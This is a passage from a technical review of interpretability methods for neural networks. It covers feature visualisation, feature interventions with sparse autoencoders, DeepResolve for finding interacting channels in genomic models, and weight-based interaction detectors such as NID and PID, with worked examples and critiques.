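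The theorem concerns guarantees about error at the worst input. It doesn't measure how often predictions about ordinary photographs fail, and people in the earlier experiments did much better than chance. The same reasoning applies to reference photographs chosen for their extreme activations, since they also don't determine the values in between.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, but not to confirm those hypotheses. They also recommend always combining visualisations with other evidence, such as real examples. They showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading.

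### Visualising the predictions of a brain model

Researchers can also test synthesis on cases where they already know roughly what the images should show. Meta's TRIBE v2 model takes features that another network computes from video and predicts the activity a brain scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) synthesised still images for seven visual regions whose preferred stimuli neuroscientists have studied for decades.

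The search increased the difference between the average predicted activity in the chosen region and the average everywhere else, because many images activate several regions together. It adjusted the waves that make up a low-resolution greyscale image, using a mild penalty but no generator trained on photographs. It ran five restarts of 3,000 steps for each region.

Images for the four early visual areas, V1 to V4, progressed from small edges to larger curves, as expected. All five images for the face area had face-like features, and those for an area that responds to motion had streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. Images for an area that responds to places had only straight lines, and someone who didn't already know the answer would hardly have guessed "places" from them. Bladon and Bent may have judged the other images generously too, since they knew what to look for.

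They also compared the predicted activity in the face area for different images:

| Image | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Synthesised image | 0.339 |

The synthesised image produced about four times the activity of the photograph, or 3.6 times after subtracting the activity for noise from both. The comparison used only one photograph, and another face might have scored higher. Still, the result fits the familiar pattern of a search finding inputs beyond the natural range. A colour version of the search reached 0.343, and its image had a face underneath fine, unnatural texture that apparently contributed to the activity.

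The restart with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The clearest face came from another run, and Bladon and Bent disclose that they substituted it for one of the five results in their published grid. They recommend choosing representative images by inspection rather than by activation. This produces better illustrations, but a researcher who expects a face will tend to choose the image that looks most like one. Showing every restart with its activation avoids this bias.

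### Strengthening and weakening a feature

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) make controlled changes to real images instead of searching for the input that produces the strongest activation. They study the latents of sparse autoencoders, which they call features, in two vision networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. In one example, the photographs that activated a feature most suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it might also have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Strengthening the feature in a photograph turned the tail bright white, which suggested that the feature responded to colour.

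The networks divide each image into patches and compute a list of activations for each one. If h is the list for one patch, z is the feature's activation there and w is the feature's direction, the method changes h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw.

Setting γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 removes the feature's contribution, and values above 1 strengthen it. The program makes this change only in the patches where the feature is most active. A separately trained decoder then turns the altered activations back into an image.

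To test the explanations, Gu and colleagues showed them to GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, together with two new photographs that were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature's activation. The model had to choose the photograph with the higher activation, so chance accuracy was again 50 per cent. They used four image collections and both vision networks, which gave eight settings. The table shows DINOv3's results on a collection of North American birds and on ImageNet, and the average over all eight settings.

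| Explanation | Birds (%) | ImageNet (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
| Strongest examples | 66.3 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Strongest examples and interventions | 68.2 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Strongest and weakest examples | 73.0 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.7 |

Adding interventions to the strongest examples raised accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but by less than one point on average, and lowered it by 3.3 points for ImageNet with DINOv3. Adding examples with low activation raised the average by five points. Borowski and colleagues had likewise found that people did better when they also saw weakly activating images. Examples with low activation provide a contrast that strong examples alone lack.

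The interventions may have helped so little because they moved the feature's activation in the intended direction only 64 per cent of the time. The decoder, like any generator, can also introduce unintended changes. The experiment didn't test images from activation maximisation, so it can't rank the two approaches. A model's choices are also only indirect evidence of what people would learn from the same images.

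### The case for extreme inputs

Nearly all of these prediction tests use ordinary photographs as test images, which puts synthesis at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of its explanations. If birds and branches always appear together in a collection, someone who mistakes a bird unit for a branch unit will still predict its response to every photograph correctly, so the test cannot measure any advantage synthesis has in separating the two. Borowski and colleagues reply that the main purpose of an explanation is to describe how a network handles natural inputs. That is reasonable for many uses, but it narrows the question from what the unit computes to how it responds to typical data.

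The difference matters when a network receives unusual inputs. For example, researchers predicted from synthesised images that a baseball would make GoogLeNet classify a grey whale as a shark, and it did. No ordinary collection would contain such an input. Similarly, the image synthesised for TRIBE v2's face area shows that the model predicts more activity for some strange patterns than for a photograph of a face, which people studying only photographs might never discover.

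A preferred input shows that a pattern is sufficient to activate a unit strongly. It doesn't show that the whole pattern is necessary, that no other pattern would work as well, or that this pattern is what activates the unit in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues, whose criticism is the most thorough, still consider visualisations useful for analysing hidden units.

The occlusion experiment is the hardest evidence for this defence to explain, because covering part of a photograph creates an unusual input and synthetic references still gave no advantage. In a more precise version, people would see photographs edited to separate features that normally occur together, such as a bird and its branch, and judge which photograph activates the unit more. If synthetic references did no better than photographs in that test, it would be hard to maintain that synthetic references isolate causes.

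## Finding interacting channels by ascent inside the network

An additive score has only one peak, ties aside, so repeated searches that settle on different peaks suggest an interaction. *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* (Liu, Zeng and Gifford, 2019) introduces DeepResolve, a method based on this principle. It runs gradient ascent on a hidden layer's activations instead of the input, and measures how much the result varies between random starts.

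Liu and Gifford (2017) developed the method in *Visualizing Feature Maps in Deep Neural Networks using DeepResolve* for networks that take DNA sequences as input. The early channels of such a network detect short patterns such as motifs, and the later layers combine them, so starting the search at the hidden layer isolates how the patterns are combined. They also search there because non-linear units can trap gradient ascent at a poor local maximum, and the upper layers usually contain fewer of these units than the lower ones.

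### The procedure

1. Choose a hidden layer with K channels, each computed at W positions. Its activations form a table H with K rows and W columns.
2. Fill H with random numbers from a normal distribution. Then use gradient ascent on H to maximise S_c(H) − λ‖H‖², where S_c is the class score.
3. Average each channel's values over the W positions, which gives one number per channel.
4. Repeat from new random starts. The published examples use ten runs.
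5. Compute the variance of each channel's number across the runs. Each run's weight is its class score, shifted so that no weight is negative, so runs that ended badly count for less.
6. Fit Gaussian mixtures with one, two and three components to the K variances. A Gaussian mixture describes a set of numbers as draws from several bell curves. Keep the mixture with the lowest Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a good fit but penalises extra components.

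DeepResolve labels the channels in the component with the lowest mean variance as additive or unimportant, and all others as non-additive.

The search lets H become negative, although real activations after a ReLU cannot be. If a channel ends below zero, its activity lowers the class score. To summarise a channel's importance, the program averages its values over the runs. If a non-additive channel is positive in some runs and negative in others, the program averages only the positive values, because the full average could be close to zero even for an important channel.

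### One optimum or two

For a linear score S = w·H, the gradient of the objective is w − 2λH. It is zero only at H = w/(2λ), so every run ends there if it continues long enough. Doubling λ halves every entry but doesn't change the ranking of the channels. Liu and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.3 to 2.8 on their networks, and the ranking changed little.

The table compares a linear score with two others, for two channels with one position each and λ = 0.5. The mixed difference uses 0 for an absent channel and 1 for a present one.

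| Score | Mixed difference | Optima | Variance of each channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: 3h₁ + 3h₂ | 0 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Like AND: h₁ + h₂ + 2 max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1) | 2 | (3, 3) | 0 |
| XOR: 3 max(0, h₁ − h₂) + 3 max(0, h₂ − h₁) | −6 | (3, −3) and (−3, 3) | 9 |

With XOR, whichever channel starts higher rises to 3 and pushes the other down to −3. If half the runs end at each optimum, each channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9.

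The AND-like score gives the same result as the additive one. The search ends near the score's optimum, where the hidden unit is on and the score equals 3h₁ + 3h₂ − 2. This differs from the additive score only by a constant, so the interaction has no visible effect there. Liu and colleagues accordingly count AND, OR and NOT as additive logic. By the mixed difference, AND and OR are interactions, so "additive" in DeepResolve means that a channel moves the score consistently in one direction. Saona and colleagues describe the corresponding distinction in genetics between magnitude epistasis, which changes only the strength of an effect, and sign epistasis, which reverses its direction.

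### How the variance can mislead

DeepResolve can also miss XOR. One of the two XOR functions from the discussion of sampling, 3s − 4 max(0, s − 0.5) with s = h₁ + h₂, reaches its highest value, 1.5, only where s = 0.5, which no combination of absent and present channels produces. With the penalty, every run ends at (0.25, 0.25), and DeepResolve labels both channels additive. The labels therefore depend both on whether the network computes XOR and on its output at activations between those that real inputs produce.

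Searching over values that real inputs never produce can cause the opposite error. Suppose a channel contributes 3 max(0, h) + 3 max(0, −h − 1). Real activations are never negative, so the second term is always zero and the channel contributes 3h. A search that allows negative values finds optima at 3 and −3, so the channel's optima have high variance even though it doesn't interact with anything.

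The penalty can also add optima. With λ = 2 instead of 0.5, the AND-like score in the table has two optima, at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), because the hidden unit can stay off if it is off at the start of a run. The channels would vary between runs but rise and fall together, whereas XOR channels move in opposite directions.

Runs that stop too early also differ. With λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, each step on a linear score removes 1 per cent of the distance to the optimum, so 37 per cent of the initial difference between any two runs remains after 100 steps. All channels converge at the same rate on a linear score, so the mixture would probably still put them in one group. In a non-linear network, some channels may converge later than others, and the mixture could misclassify them as interacting.

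The mixture compares the variances only with one another. If all the channels in a layer took part in XOR interactions and had similar variances, they would form a single group, and DeepResolve would label them all additive. Averaging over positions can also hide an interaction. If a motif raises the score on the left of a sequence or on the right, but not in both places, the search may give its channel the values (3, −3) in some runs and (−3, 3) in others. The average is 0 in every run.

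A high variance also doesn't show which channel is a channel's partner. If channels 1 and 2 form one XOR pair and channels 3 and 4 form another, all four can have the same variance. To find the pairs, the experimenter has to look for two channels whose signs are opposite in every run. Two unrelated channels that each take either sign half the time would have opposite signs in all of ten runs about once in 1,000 cases. Since 48 such channels form 1,128 pairs, about one unrelated pair would look like XOR on average.

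Measuring a pair directly requires changing both members, separately and together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) does this for MLPs, the blocks of fully connected layers in a language model. The model completes sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the metric is the mean logit of endings above 32 minus the mean logit of the other endings. To remove an MLP, the experiment replaces its output with the average over prompts whose starting year ends in 01. If Y is the metric after removing the MLPs in brackets, the interaction is

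Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(none).

This is the mixed difference with the opposite sign, because a feature here is present unless it is removed. Each MLP is less effective without the other when the value is negative, and more effective when it is positive.

Earlier researchers had described the first MLPs mostly as a chain, each using the output of those before it. Such a chain should make the values negative, and they were negative for MLP0 with MLP1, MLP2 and MLP3, and for MLP1 with MLP3. But MLP2 had positive values with both MLP1 and MLP3, so it partly compensates when either is missing. DeepResolve would probably not distinguish dependence, which resembles AND, from compensation, which resembles OR, because neither needs to produce a second optimum.

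### Patterns planted in synthetic DNA

Liu and Gifford tested the method on 40,000 random sequences of 200 letters, labelled 1 if exactly one of the patterns CGCTTG and CAGATG was present. They trained a network with 32 filters and ran the ascent ten times. The filters that had learned the two patterns ended with opposite signs in all ten runs, as expected for XOR, and had the largest variances.

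Liu and Gifford then trained a network on four classes, two defined by AND and two by OR. The variances were small, and the planted patterns ranked highest in every class, but the AND and OR classes looked much the same. They explain that the network gives a higher score when both patterns are present, whichever rule defines the class. One filter also scored highly although it matched none of the planted patterns.

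The 2019 test combined the two kinds of logic. Liu and colleagues made 100,000 sequences containing patterns from a set of three and labelled a sequence 1 if it contained CAGGTC and exactly one of GCTCAT and CGCTTG. They added 20,000 random sequences labelled 0. The network ranked a randomly chosen positive sequence above a randomly chosen negative one 98.5 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.985). DeepResolve classified the filters for GCTCAT and CGCTTG as non-additive and those for CAGGTC as additive.

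For comparison, they applied DeepLIFT and two versions of saliency to one positive and one negative sequence. The positive sequence could contain only one member of the XOR pair, so the scores gave no information about the other. The negative sequence contained all three patterns, and each method gave all three the same sign. One input may therefore not be enough to recognise XOR. DeepLIFT could still detect it from several chosen inputs, since comparing sequences with one pattern, the other, both and neither would reveal the reversal.

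These experiments are good evidence that DeepResolve can detect XOR in a trained network. However, they use small networks and strong, known interactions, and don't establish how often the method misses weaker ones.

### Networks that predict protein binding

Liu and colleagues next trained 422 small networks, one for each experiment that had mapped where a transcription factor binds to DNA. The positive examples were 101-letter sequences centred on the factor's known motif, and the negative examples were shuffled versions of them. Each network had 16 filters, each 25 letters wide, and the average AUC across the networks was 0.937.

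DeepResolve found only additive channels in 420 of the 422 networks. Liu and colleagues conclude that the logic of single-protein binding is mostly additive and that XOR is unlikely. The result suggests that these networks rarely used XOR, but DeepResolve would also have classed AND and OR as additive. The networks could also fit the training data largely without learning interactions, because recognising the central motif is nearly enough to tell a binding site from a shuffled sequence.

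They also checked whether the most important filters matched the known motif. The table gives the number of networks, out of 422, with a match in the top filter or among the top five. Chance would produce a match that meets the looser threshold (p < 0.5) half the time, and one that meets the stricter threshold (p < 0.05) 5 per cent of the time.

| Method | Top one, looser | Top one, stricter | Top five, looser | Top five, stricter |
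|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResolve | 412 | 407 | 422 | 421 |
| DeepLIFT | 418 | 418 | 421 | 421 |
| Saliency × activation | 404 | 393 | 420 | 420 |
| Saliency | 388 | 377 | 420 | 420 |
| Enhanced DeepMotif | 217 | 89 | 343 | 147 |

The looser top-five column is weak evidence, because five unrelated filters would include a match about 97 per cent of the time. On the stricter threshold, DeepResolve found the motif in nearly three times as many networks as enhanced DeepMotif, which searches over the input from several random starts. But the other methods all rank trained filters, while DeepMotif has to build a sequence from scratch. Saliency does almost as well as DeepResolve among the top five, so most of the advantage seems to come from ranking trained filters.

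DeepLIFT ranked the correct filter first more often than DeepResolve, although a test on the ranks found no significant difference between them. DeepLIFT averaged its scores over all the positive training sequences, whereas DeepResolve used no sequences, which is useful when the training data are unavailable.

Finding the motif among the top five filters is also fairly easy when there are only 16. But the 2017 networks had 128 filters and read 200 letters, and DeepResolve still found the motif among the top five in 419 of 422 networks at the stricter threshold. It sometimes gives a high rank to a filter that matters little. Among the top quarter of filters from the 2019 networks, 67 of 1,688 were only weakly active on positive sequences and did not match the motif even at the looser threshold. DeepLIFT had 12 such filters and saliency had 35.

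### Channels that raise a class score

Researchers can call a channel class-activated either because it is active when the class is present or because its activity raises the class score. *ChannelExplorer* (2025) displays channel activations as maps over the image and uses them to study how well a network separates classes. A map may show a channel responding to fur or a dog's head, but a channel can be highly active on dogs without affecting the dog score.

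*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares channels' activations with their contributions to the classifier's decision. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so many active channels matter little to any one decision. Unlike activations after a ReLU, contributions can also be negative. In the earlier layers of ResNet-50, channels that made large positive contributions also tended to make large negative ones, so labelling such a channel as simply for or against a class would be misleading.

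In DeepResolve, ascent increases the positive channels because they raise the class score. The negative channels often detect patterns that belong to other classes. Liu and Gifford describe this as a process of elimination, and warn that a network may do well by recognising what an input is not. They suggest adding random sequences that contain none of the patterns to the negative examples, so that elimination no longer works.

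Elimination also complicates comparisons between classes. Liu and colleagues made four classes. The first contained GATA and CAGATG, the second TCAT and CAGATG, the third GATA and TCAT, and the fourth only CGCTTG. Any two of the first three share one pattern, but no sequence has two labels, so the labels don't show this overlap. To recover it, the method sets negative channel scores to zero and computes the correlation between classes.

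For example, suppose a layer has eight channels, and only the first four, for GATA, CAGATG, TCAT and CGCTTG, have non-zero scores. Those scores are (3, 3, −3, −3) for the first class and (−3, 3, 3, −3) for the second. The correlation over all eight channels is 0, because the shared patterns and the patterns used for elimination cancel. Setting the negative scores to zero gives (3, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3, 0), which raises the correlation to 0.33. In the trained network, this procedure gave all three related pairs higher similarity, whereas the last layer's weights made two of those pairs look like opposites.

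### The 919 outputs of DeepSEA

DeepSEA is a larger network that takes 1,000 letters of DNA as input and makes 919 predictions about the middle 200. The predictions cover which proteins bind there, whether the DNA is accessible, and which chemical marks are on the histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. Liu and colleagues ran the ascent on the 480 channels that feed its third convolutional layer and computed the similarity of every pair of outputs.

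Many of the resulting clusters match known biology. SMC3 and RAD21, which belong to the same protein complex, were in one cluster, and c-Fos and JunD, which bind DNA together, were in another. Correlating the training labels found the first pair but could miss the second. The outputs for accessible DNA resembled those for proteins that help activate genes and were negatively correlated with those for known repressors.

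The matrix doesn't show how two proteins affect each other. ELK1 and GABP compete, yet they clustered together just as cooperating proteins did. Proteins that recognise similar patterns will share channels even if neither affects the other's binding. The similarities also depend on the layer, since layers nearer the input detect simpler patterns that more outputs share. Liu and colleagues judged the clusters mainly by finding known relationships in them, and didn't measure how many similar pairs had no known relationship.

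They also report that most of DeepSEA's outputs use additive logic. They describe two exceptions in the same words they use for the 422 separate networks, so the count may be a copying error. They suggest that DeepSEA may have failed to learn XOR because most training sequences are negative for any given output, which leaves few examples of complex rules. XOR may therefore be more common in cells than in DeepSEA.

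### Channel 179

DeepResolve identifies the important channels but not what they detect. Liu and colleagues therefore ran ordinary activation maximisation for each of the 480 channels, over the 51 letters that affect it, starting from the ten training fragments that activated it most. For 218 channels, the resulting sequences closely matched known motifs in JASPAR.

Channel 179 produced either the motif of the protein REST or its reverse complement, depending on the starting fragment. These are two facets of one concept, because they are the same site read from opposite strands of DNA. The strands run in opposite directions and pair A with T and C with G, so GATA on one strand is TATC on the other.

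Channel 77 instead produced a motif followed by its reverse complement in a single sequence. In channel 179, the two patterns may compete for the same letters. Starting from real fragments helped find both patterns, but the results don't show whether random starts would also have found them, or how much more strongly the channel responds to one than the other.

DeepResolve's own search represents channel 179 as a single row of H, whichever strand its motif is on, so the search cannot detect when an output responds differently to the motif's two orientations.

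### Combinations that images can produce

Ascent in a hidden layer may reach an optimum that no input can produce, because the channels all depend on the same letters or pixels. For example, if two motif detectors take the same DNA letters as input, it may be impossible for one sequence to activate both strongly, even if that combination would strongly activate the next layer.

*Feature Visualization* explored combinations of neurons by optimising images for two at once. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, for instance, produced a mosaic without colour. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, turned this into a systematic test of which combinations an image can produce. They treat the activations of two units as a point y in a plane and search for images that move the point as far as possible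 in a chosen direction. If h is an arrow of length 1 in that direction, the objective is

(y·h)⁵ / ‖y‖⁴.

The objective equals the length of y times the fifth power of the cosine of the angle between y and h. Because the cosine of 60 degrees is one half, a y that is 60 degrees from h must be 32 times as long to score as well as one aligned with h. The objective therefore favours strong activations but heavily penalises the wrong balance between the units.

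For each pair of units in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), they searched in 60 evenly spaced directions, with five random starts for each. They first maximised each unit alone and scaled the axes so that 1 is the highest activation this unrestricted search found. They plotted the results over the activations from ordinary photographs to distinguish combinations that are only rare in photographs from those that are hard to produce at all.

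In one early layer, Hamblin and colleagues chose the two units whose activations were most negatively correlated on photographs. The units respond to stripes of opposite orientation. The search could raise either unit while lowering the other, and could lower both, but raising both together was very difficult. That is the only combination in which both activations would pass the ReLU that follows. They suggest that the network has learned to prevent it because it would cause errors later. Other negatively correlated pairs could be raised together without this difficulty, so a negative correlation may only mean that two features seldom appear in the same photograph.

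Two other pairs had correlations near zero on photographs but behaved differently in the search. In one pair, each unit's activation fell in proportion as the other's rose, so both could reach about half their maximum together. In the other, both could come close to their maximum together. The correlation therefore did not predict whether the units competed.

Two units can be impossible to activate together even if the next layer simply adds their activations, so this competition isn't an interaction as measured by the mixed difference. But if no image can activate both units, an experimenter can measure the output with both active only by setting the hidden activations directly. The result then shows how the later layers respond to a state that no image produces.

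Hamblin and colleagues show only a few pairs, chosen for their correlations, and five failed searches don't prove that a combination is impossible. Testing every pair would also take a lot of computation. A layer with 200 channels has 19,900 pairs, so running 300 searches for each would mean almost six million searches.

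## Reading pairwise interactions from the weights

Ascent on hidden channels can give evidence that a channel interacts with something, but it doesn't identify the partner, and running new searches for every pair soon takes too much computation. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which needs much less computation. It scores every pair of input features using only the trained weights, without running the network. It applies to fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer.

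### Meeting at a hidden unit

The output of such a network is a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. If none of those units depends on both x₁ and x₂, the sum splits into a part without x₁ and a part without x₂, and the mixed difference is zero. Tsang and colleagues proved more generally that features can interact only if paths of non-zero weights connect all of them to a common hidden unit.

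The rule excludes very little by itself, because trained weights are rarely exactly zero and nearly every pair meets somewhere. NID therefore gives each pair a strength, counting only the units in the first hidden layer:

ω(i,j) = Σ_s z_s min(|w_si|, |w_sj|).

Here w_si is the weight from feature i to unit s, and z_s is the unit's influence on the output. The program computes this influence by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output, then adding the products. If a unit feeds two later units with weights 1 and −0.5, and these feed the output with weights 1.5 and 1, its influence is 1 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Raising the unit's value by 1 can change the output by at most this amount, because the slope of a ReLU never exceeds 1.

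Suppose a network has three features and two first-layer units, with these influences and absolute weights:

| Unit | Influence | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Weight on x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The pair scores are:

- x₁ and x₂: 2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.65
- x₁ and x₃: 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30
- x₂ and x₃: 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

The third feature has a large weight into unit 2, but neither of the other features does, so both its interaction scores are low. The score uses the smaller weight because a unit that receives only one feature cannot make it interact with another. The larger weight or the ordinary average would still be positive for such a unit.

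Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average on synthetic data, and the minimum ranked the most correct interactions ahead of the first false one. They also studied a single ReLU unit, max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with both features between −1 and 1. In the best quadratic approximation to this unit, the coefficient of x₁x₂ is between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller weight. However, the calculation leaves out the unit's bias, the constant added before the ReLU.

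### Separating the effects of single features

A network may use one hidden unit to carry the effects of two features that don't interact, and NID would then give the pair a high score. Tsang and colleagues took two precautions against this during training. The first was an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the training error and so pushes unimportant weights towards zero.

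The penalty can also encourage features to share a unit. Suppose part of a network has to compute x₁ + x₂ using units that stay on for every input. A single unit can do this with weights of 0.71 on each feature and 1.41 on its output, a total of 2.83. Two separate units need weights totalling at least 4. If the penalty leaves out biases, the shared unit has the smaller penalty, even though x₁ and x₂ don't interact in the sum.

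The second precaution avoids this problem by giving each feature its own small network, whose output is added to the main network's. The penalty applies only to the main network, so moving the effects of single features into the small networks can reduce it.

### Ten synthetic functions

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten formulas, each with ten features and known interactions. For each formula they generated 30,000 data points and trained networks with four hidden layers. They measured success by the AUC, which here is the chance that a pair that interacts scores higher than a pair that doesn't. The table gives the average over all ten formulas and the results for four of them. Additive Groves, the strongest of the older methods, compares groups of regression trees that are allowed to use an interaction against groups that are not.

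| Method | Average | Function 2 | Function 4 | Function 5 | Function 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of variance | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| RuleFit | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| NID, main network only | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| NID, with separate networks | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The separate networks helped on functions 2 and 4, which contain strong effects of single features, but hurt on function 6. That function includes the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), whose three features interact. When x₁₀ is close to 1, the term is roughly 1 + x₈²/2 + x₉²/2, which is additive. The separate networks learned these parabolas, so little of the interaction was left for the main network to learn.

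The benchmark counts the resulting low scores as NID errors, but they may describe the trained network correctly. For this reason, Oh also tests explanation methods on the true function, so that any error comes from the method. NID can't be tested this way, because the true function is a formula with no weights. A better test of NID would compare its scores with mixed differences measured in the same trained network.

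In a larger test with 1,000 features and 950 true pairs, NID achieved an AUC of 0.984. With 499,500 possible pairs, this means that an average of about 8,000 false pairs ranked above each true one. Many true pairs may still have been near the top, but an AUC this high doesn't guarantee a usable shortlist.

Another version of NID looks for interacting groups of any size by taking the two largest weights at each unit, then the three largest, and so on. It tends to report x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ as a single three-way interaction, although the expression contains only pairwise interactions. On one set of simulated data with 200 features, 90 per cent of the pairs it reported were real, but it found only 21 per cent of the real pairs. These pairs were products of features, and a method designed for products found all of them.

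The interaction between longitude and latitude scored highly on California house prices, as one would expect. Tsang and colleagues built an additive model and added the top-ranked interactions until it predicted as well as the full network. About two interactions recovered 99 per cent of the full network's improvement over a purely additive model. On a letter-recognition task with 16 features, the method returned a single interaction among all 16, which predicts well but does not narrow down which features interact.

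### Persistence Interaction Detection

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, replaced NID's formula with a measure of how long a group of features stays connected as weaker connections come into play. Their method, Persistence Interaction Detection (PID), works as follows:

1. Divide the absolute value of every weight by the largest in the network.
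2. Lower a threshold from 1 towards 0, keeping only connections at or above it.
3. At each first-layer unit, record the threshold at which a group of features is first connected to the unit and the unit to the output. This is the group's birth.
4. Record the threshold at which another feature joins. This is its death.
5. Square the difference between birth and death, and add up the results for the same group over all units. A pair's score is the sum for all groups that contain it.

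Suppose a unit has scaled weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on three features and a weight of 0.8 on the output. The group of the first two features is born at 0.7 and dies at 0.2, so its lifetime is 0.5.

Liu, Wang and colleagues proved that a small change in the scaled weights can change a PID score only by a limited amount. But PID can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Halving a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. In the example, the incoming weights become 0.45, 0.35 and 0.1, and the outgoing weight becomes 1.6. If 1.6 is now the largest weight in the network, dividing by it reduces the group's lifetime to 0.16. NID's score stays the same, because the smaller weight halves and the influence doubles.

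On the ten synthetic functions, PID averaged 0.957 and NID 0.951 when applied to the same networks. PID scored higher on seven functions and lower on one, mostly by small margins. How the networks were trained seems to matter more than which method is used. NID averaged 0.92 in the 2017 paper on networks of the same shape, and its rise to 0.951 is about five times the gap between NID and PID. Liu, Wang and colleagues also found both methods sensitive to the strength of the penalty.

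Later comparisons mostly support NID as a fast way to rank pairs. *META-ANOVA* (2024) found that NID and PID did slightly better on ten such functions than its own method, which works with any kind of model. *Detecting statistical interactions in immune receptor data* (Minotto, Hobæk Haff and colleagues, 2025) compared NID with six other methods on simulated chains of 15 amino acids. NID was several orders of magnitude faster, but methods based on random forests or on searches through logical rules were best at finding interactions among three or more features.

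A ranking still needs a cutoff, and Gao and Sun class NID among the methods that leave this choice to the user. The additive model of Tsang and colleagues supplies a cutoff, but that cutoff reflects how useful the pairs are for prediction and gives no error rate. *DeepROCK* (2023) is designed to limit the expected share of false pairs among those reported, to 20 per cent in its simulations.

### When the score and the interaction disagree

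NID's formula omits the bias, which can determine whether features interact at all. A ReLU unit that is on for every input outputs its weighted sum, which is linear, so it creates no interaction. The table compares NID scores with mixed differences for five networks with one hidden layer and two features, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The mixed difference is computed with the features at −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, and s stands for x₁ + x₂.

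| Output | NID score | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|
| max(0, s) | 1 | 2 |
| max(0, s + 1) | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, s + 2) | 1 | 0 |
| max(0, s) + max(0, −s) | 2 | 4 |
| max(0, s) − 0.9 max(0, −s) | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The first three networks have the same weights and therefore the same score. In the third, the bias keeps the unit on throughout, so the output is x₁ + x₂ + 2. Multiplying both feature weights and the bias by ten would raise the score to 10 but leave the interaction at zero.

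A possible correction for this is to run the data through the network and exclude units that never switch off, but in a deeper network that can remove real interactions from the ranking. An always-on unit can pass the sum x₁ + x₂ to a later unit that does switch, and the features then interact there.

The last two networks illustrate cancellation. Each has two units with the same incoming weights. The two networks' NID scores are nearly equal, but the interaction is twenty times stronger in one than in the other. The scores don't reflect this difference because NID uses absolute values, so two units that oppose each other count as much as two that work together. Tsang and colleagues mention exact cancellation and consider it highly unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation doesn't require such a coincidence and is enough to make a score misleading.

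NID can also miss an interaction completely. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1 and feed separate first-layer units, and a second-layer unit outputs max(0, max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1). This is the AND function, with a mixed difference of 1, but NID scores the interaction 0. The features meet at a common unit in the second layer, as the theorem requires, but the formula counts only first-layer units. Tsang and colleagues limited NID to the first layer because it was faster and worked well in their experiments.

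### Genetic variants and breast cancer

In *Are gene-by-environment interactions leveraged in multi-modality neural networks for breast cancer prediction?*, Isgut, Hornback and colleagues (2024) applied NID to networks that predict whether a woman will develop breast cancer within ten years. The data came from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and covered about 193,000 women, 5,174 of whom developed the disease. The networks used 318 genetic variants and 27 other features, such as age and menopause, which form 59,340 pairs. Removing or merging some of the non-genetic features left 53,628 pairs to test.

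They trained ten networks on different random splits of the data and used a t-test to check whether each pair's average score was above zero. After correcting for the number of pairs, they found 248 significant interactions, about 95 per cent of them between two variants. The two variants with the largest individual effects, near the genes *MKL1* and *MAP3K1*, also formed one of the highest-scoring pairs.

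The test is poorly suited to this purpose because NID scores cannot be negative. Any pair with non-zero weights into a common unit has an average score above zero, whether or not it interacts. With ten networks and this correction, a pair passes if its average is more than about four times its standard deviation. A score of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01 would pass, while a score of 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20 would not. "Significant" therefore means that the networks gave the pair consistently positive scores. The ten training sets also overlapped heavily, which makes the networks more likely to agree.

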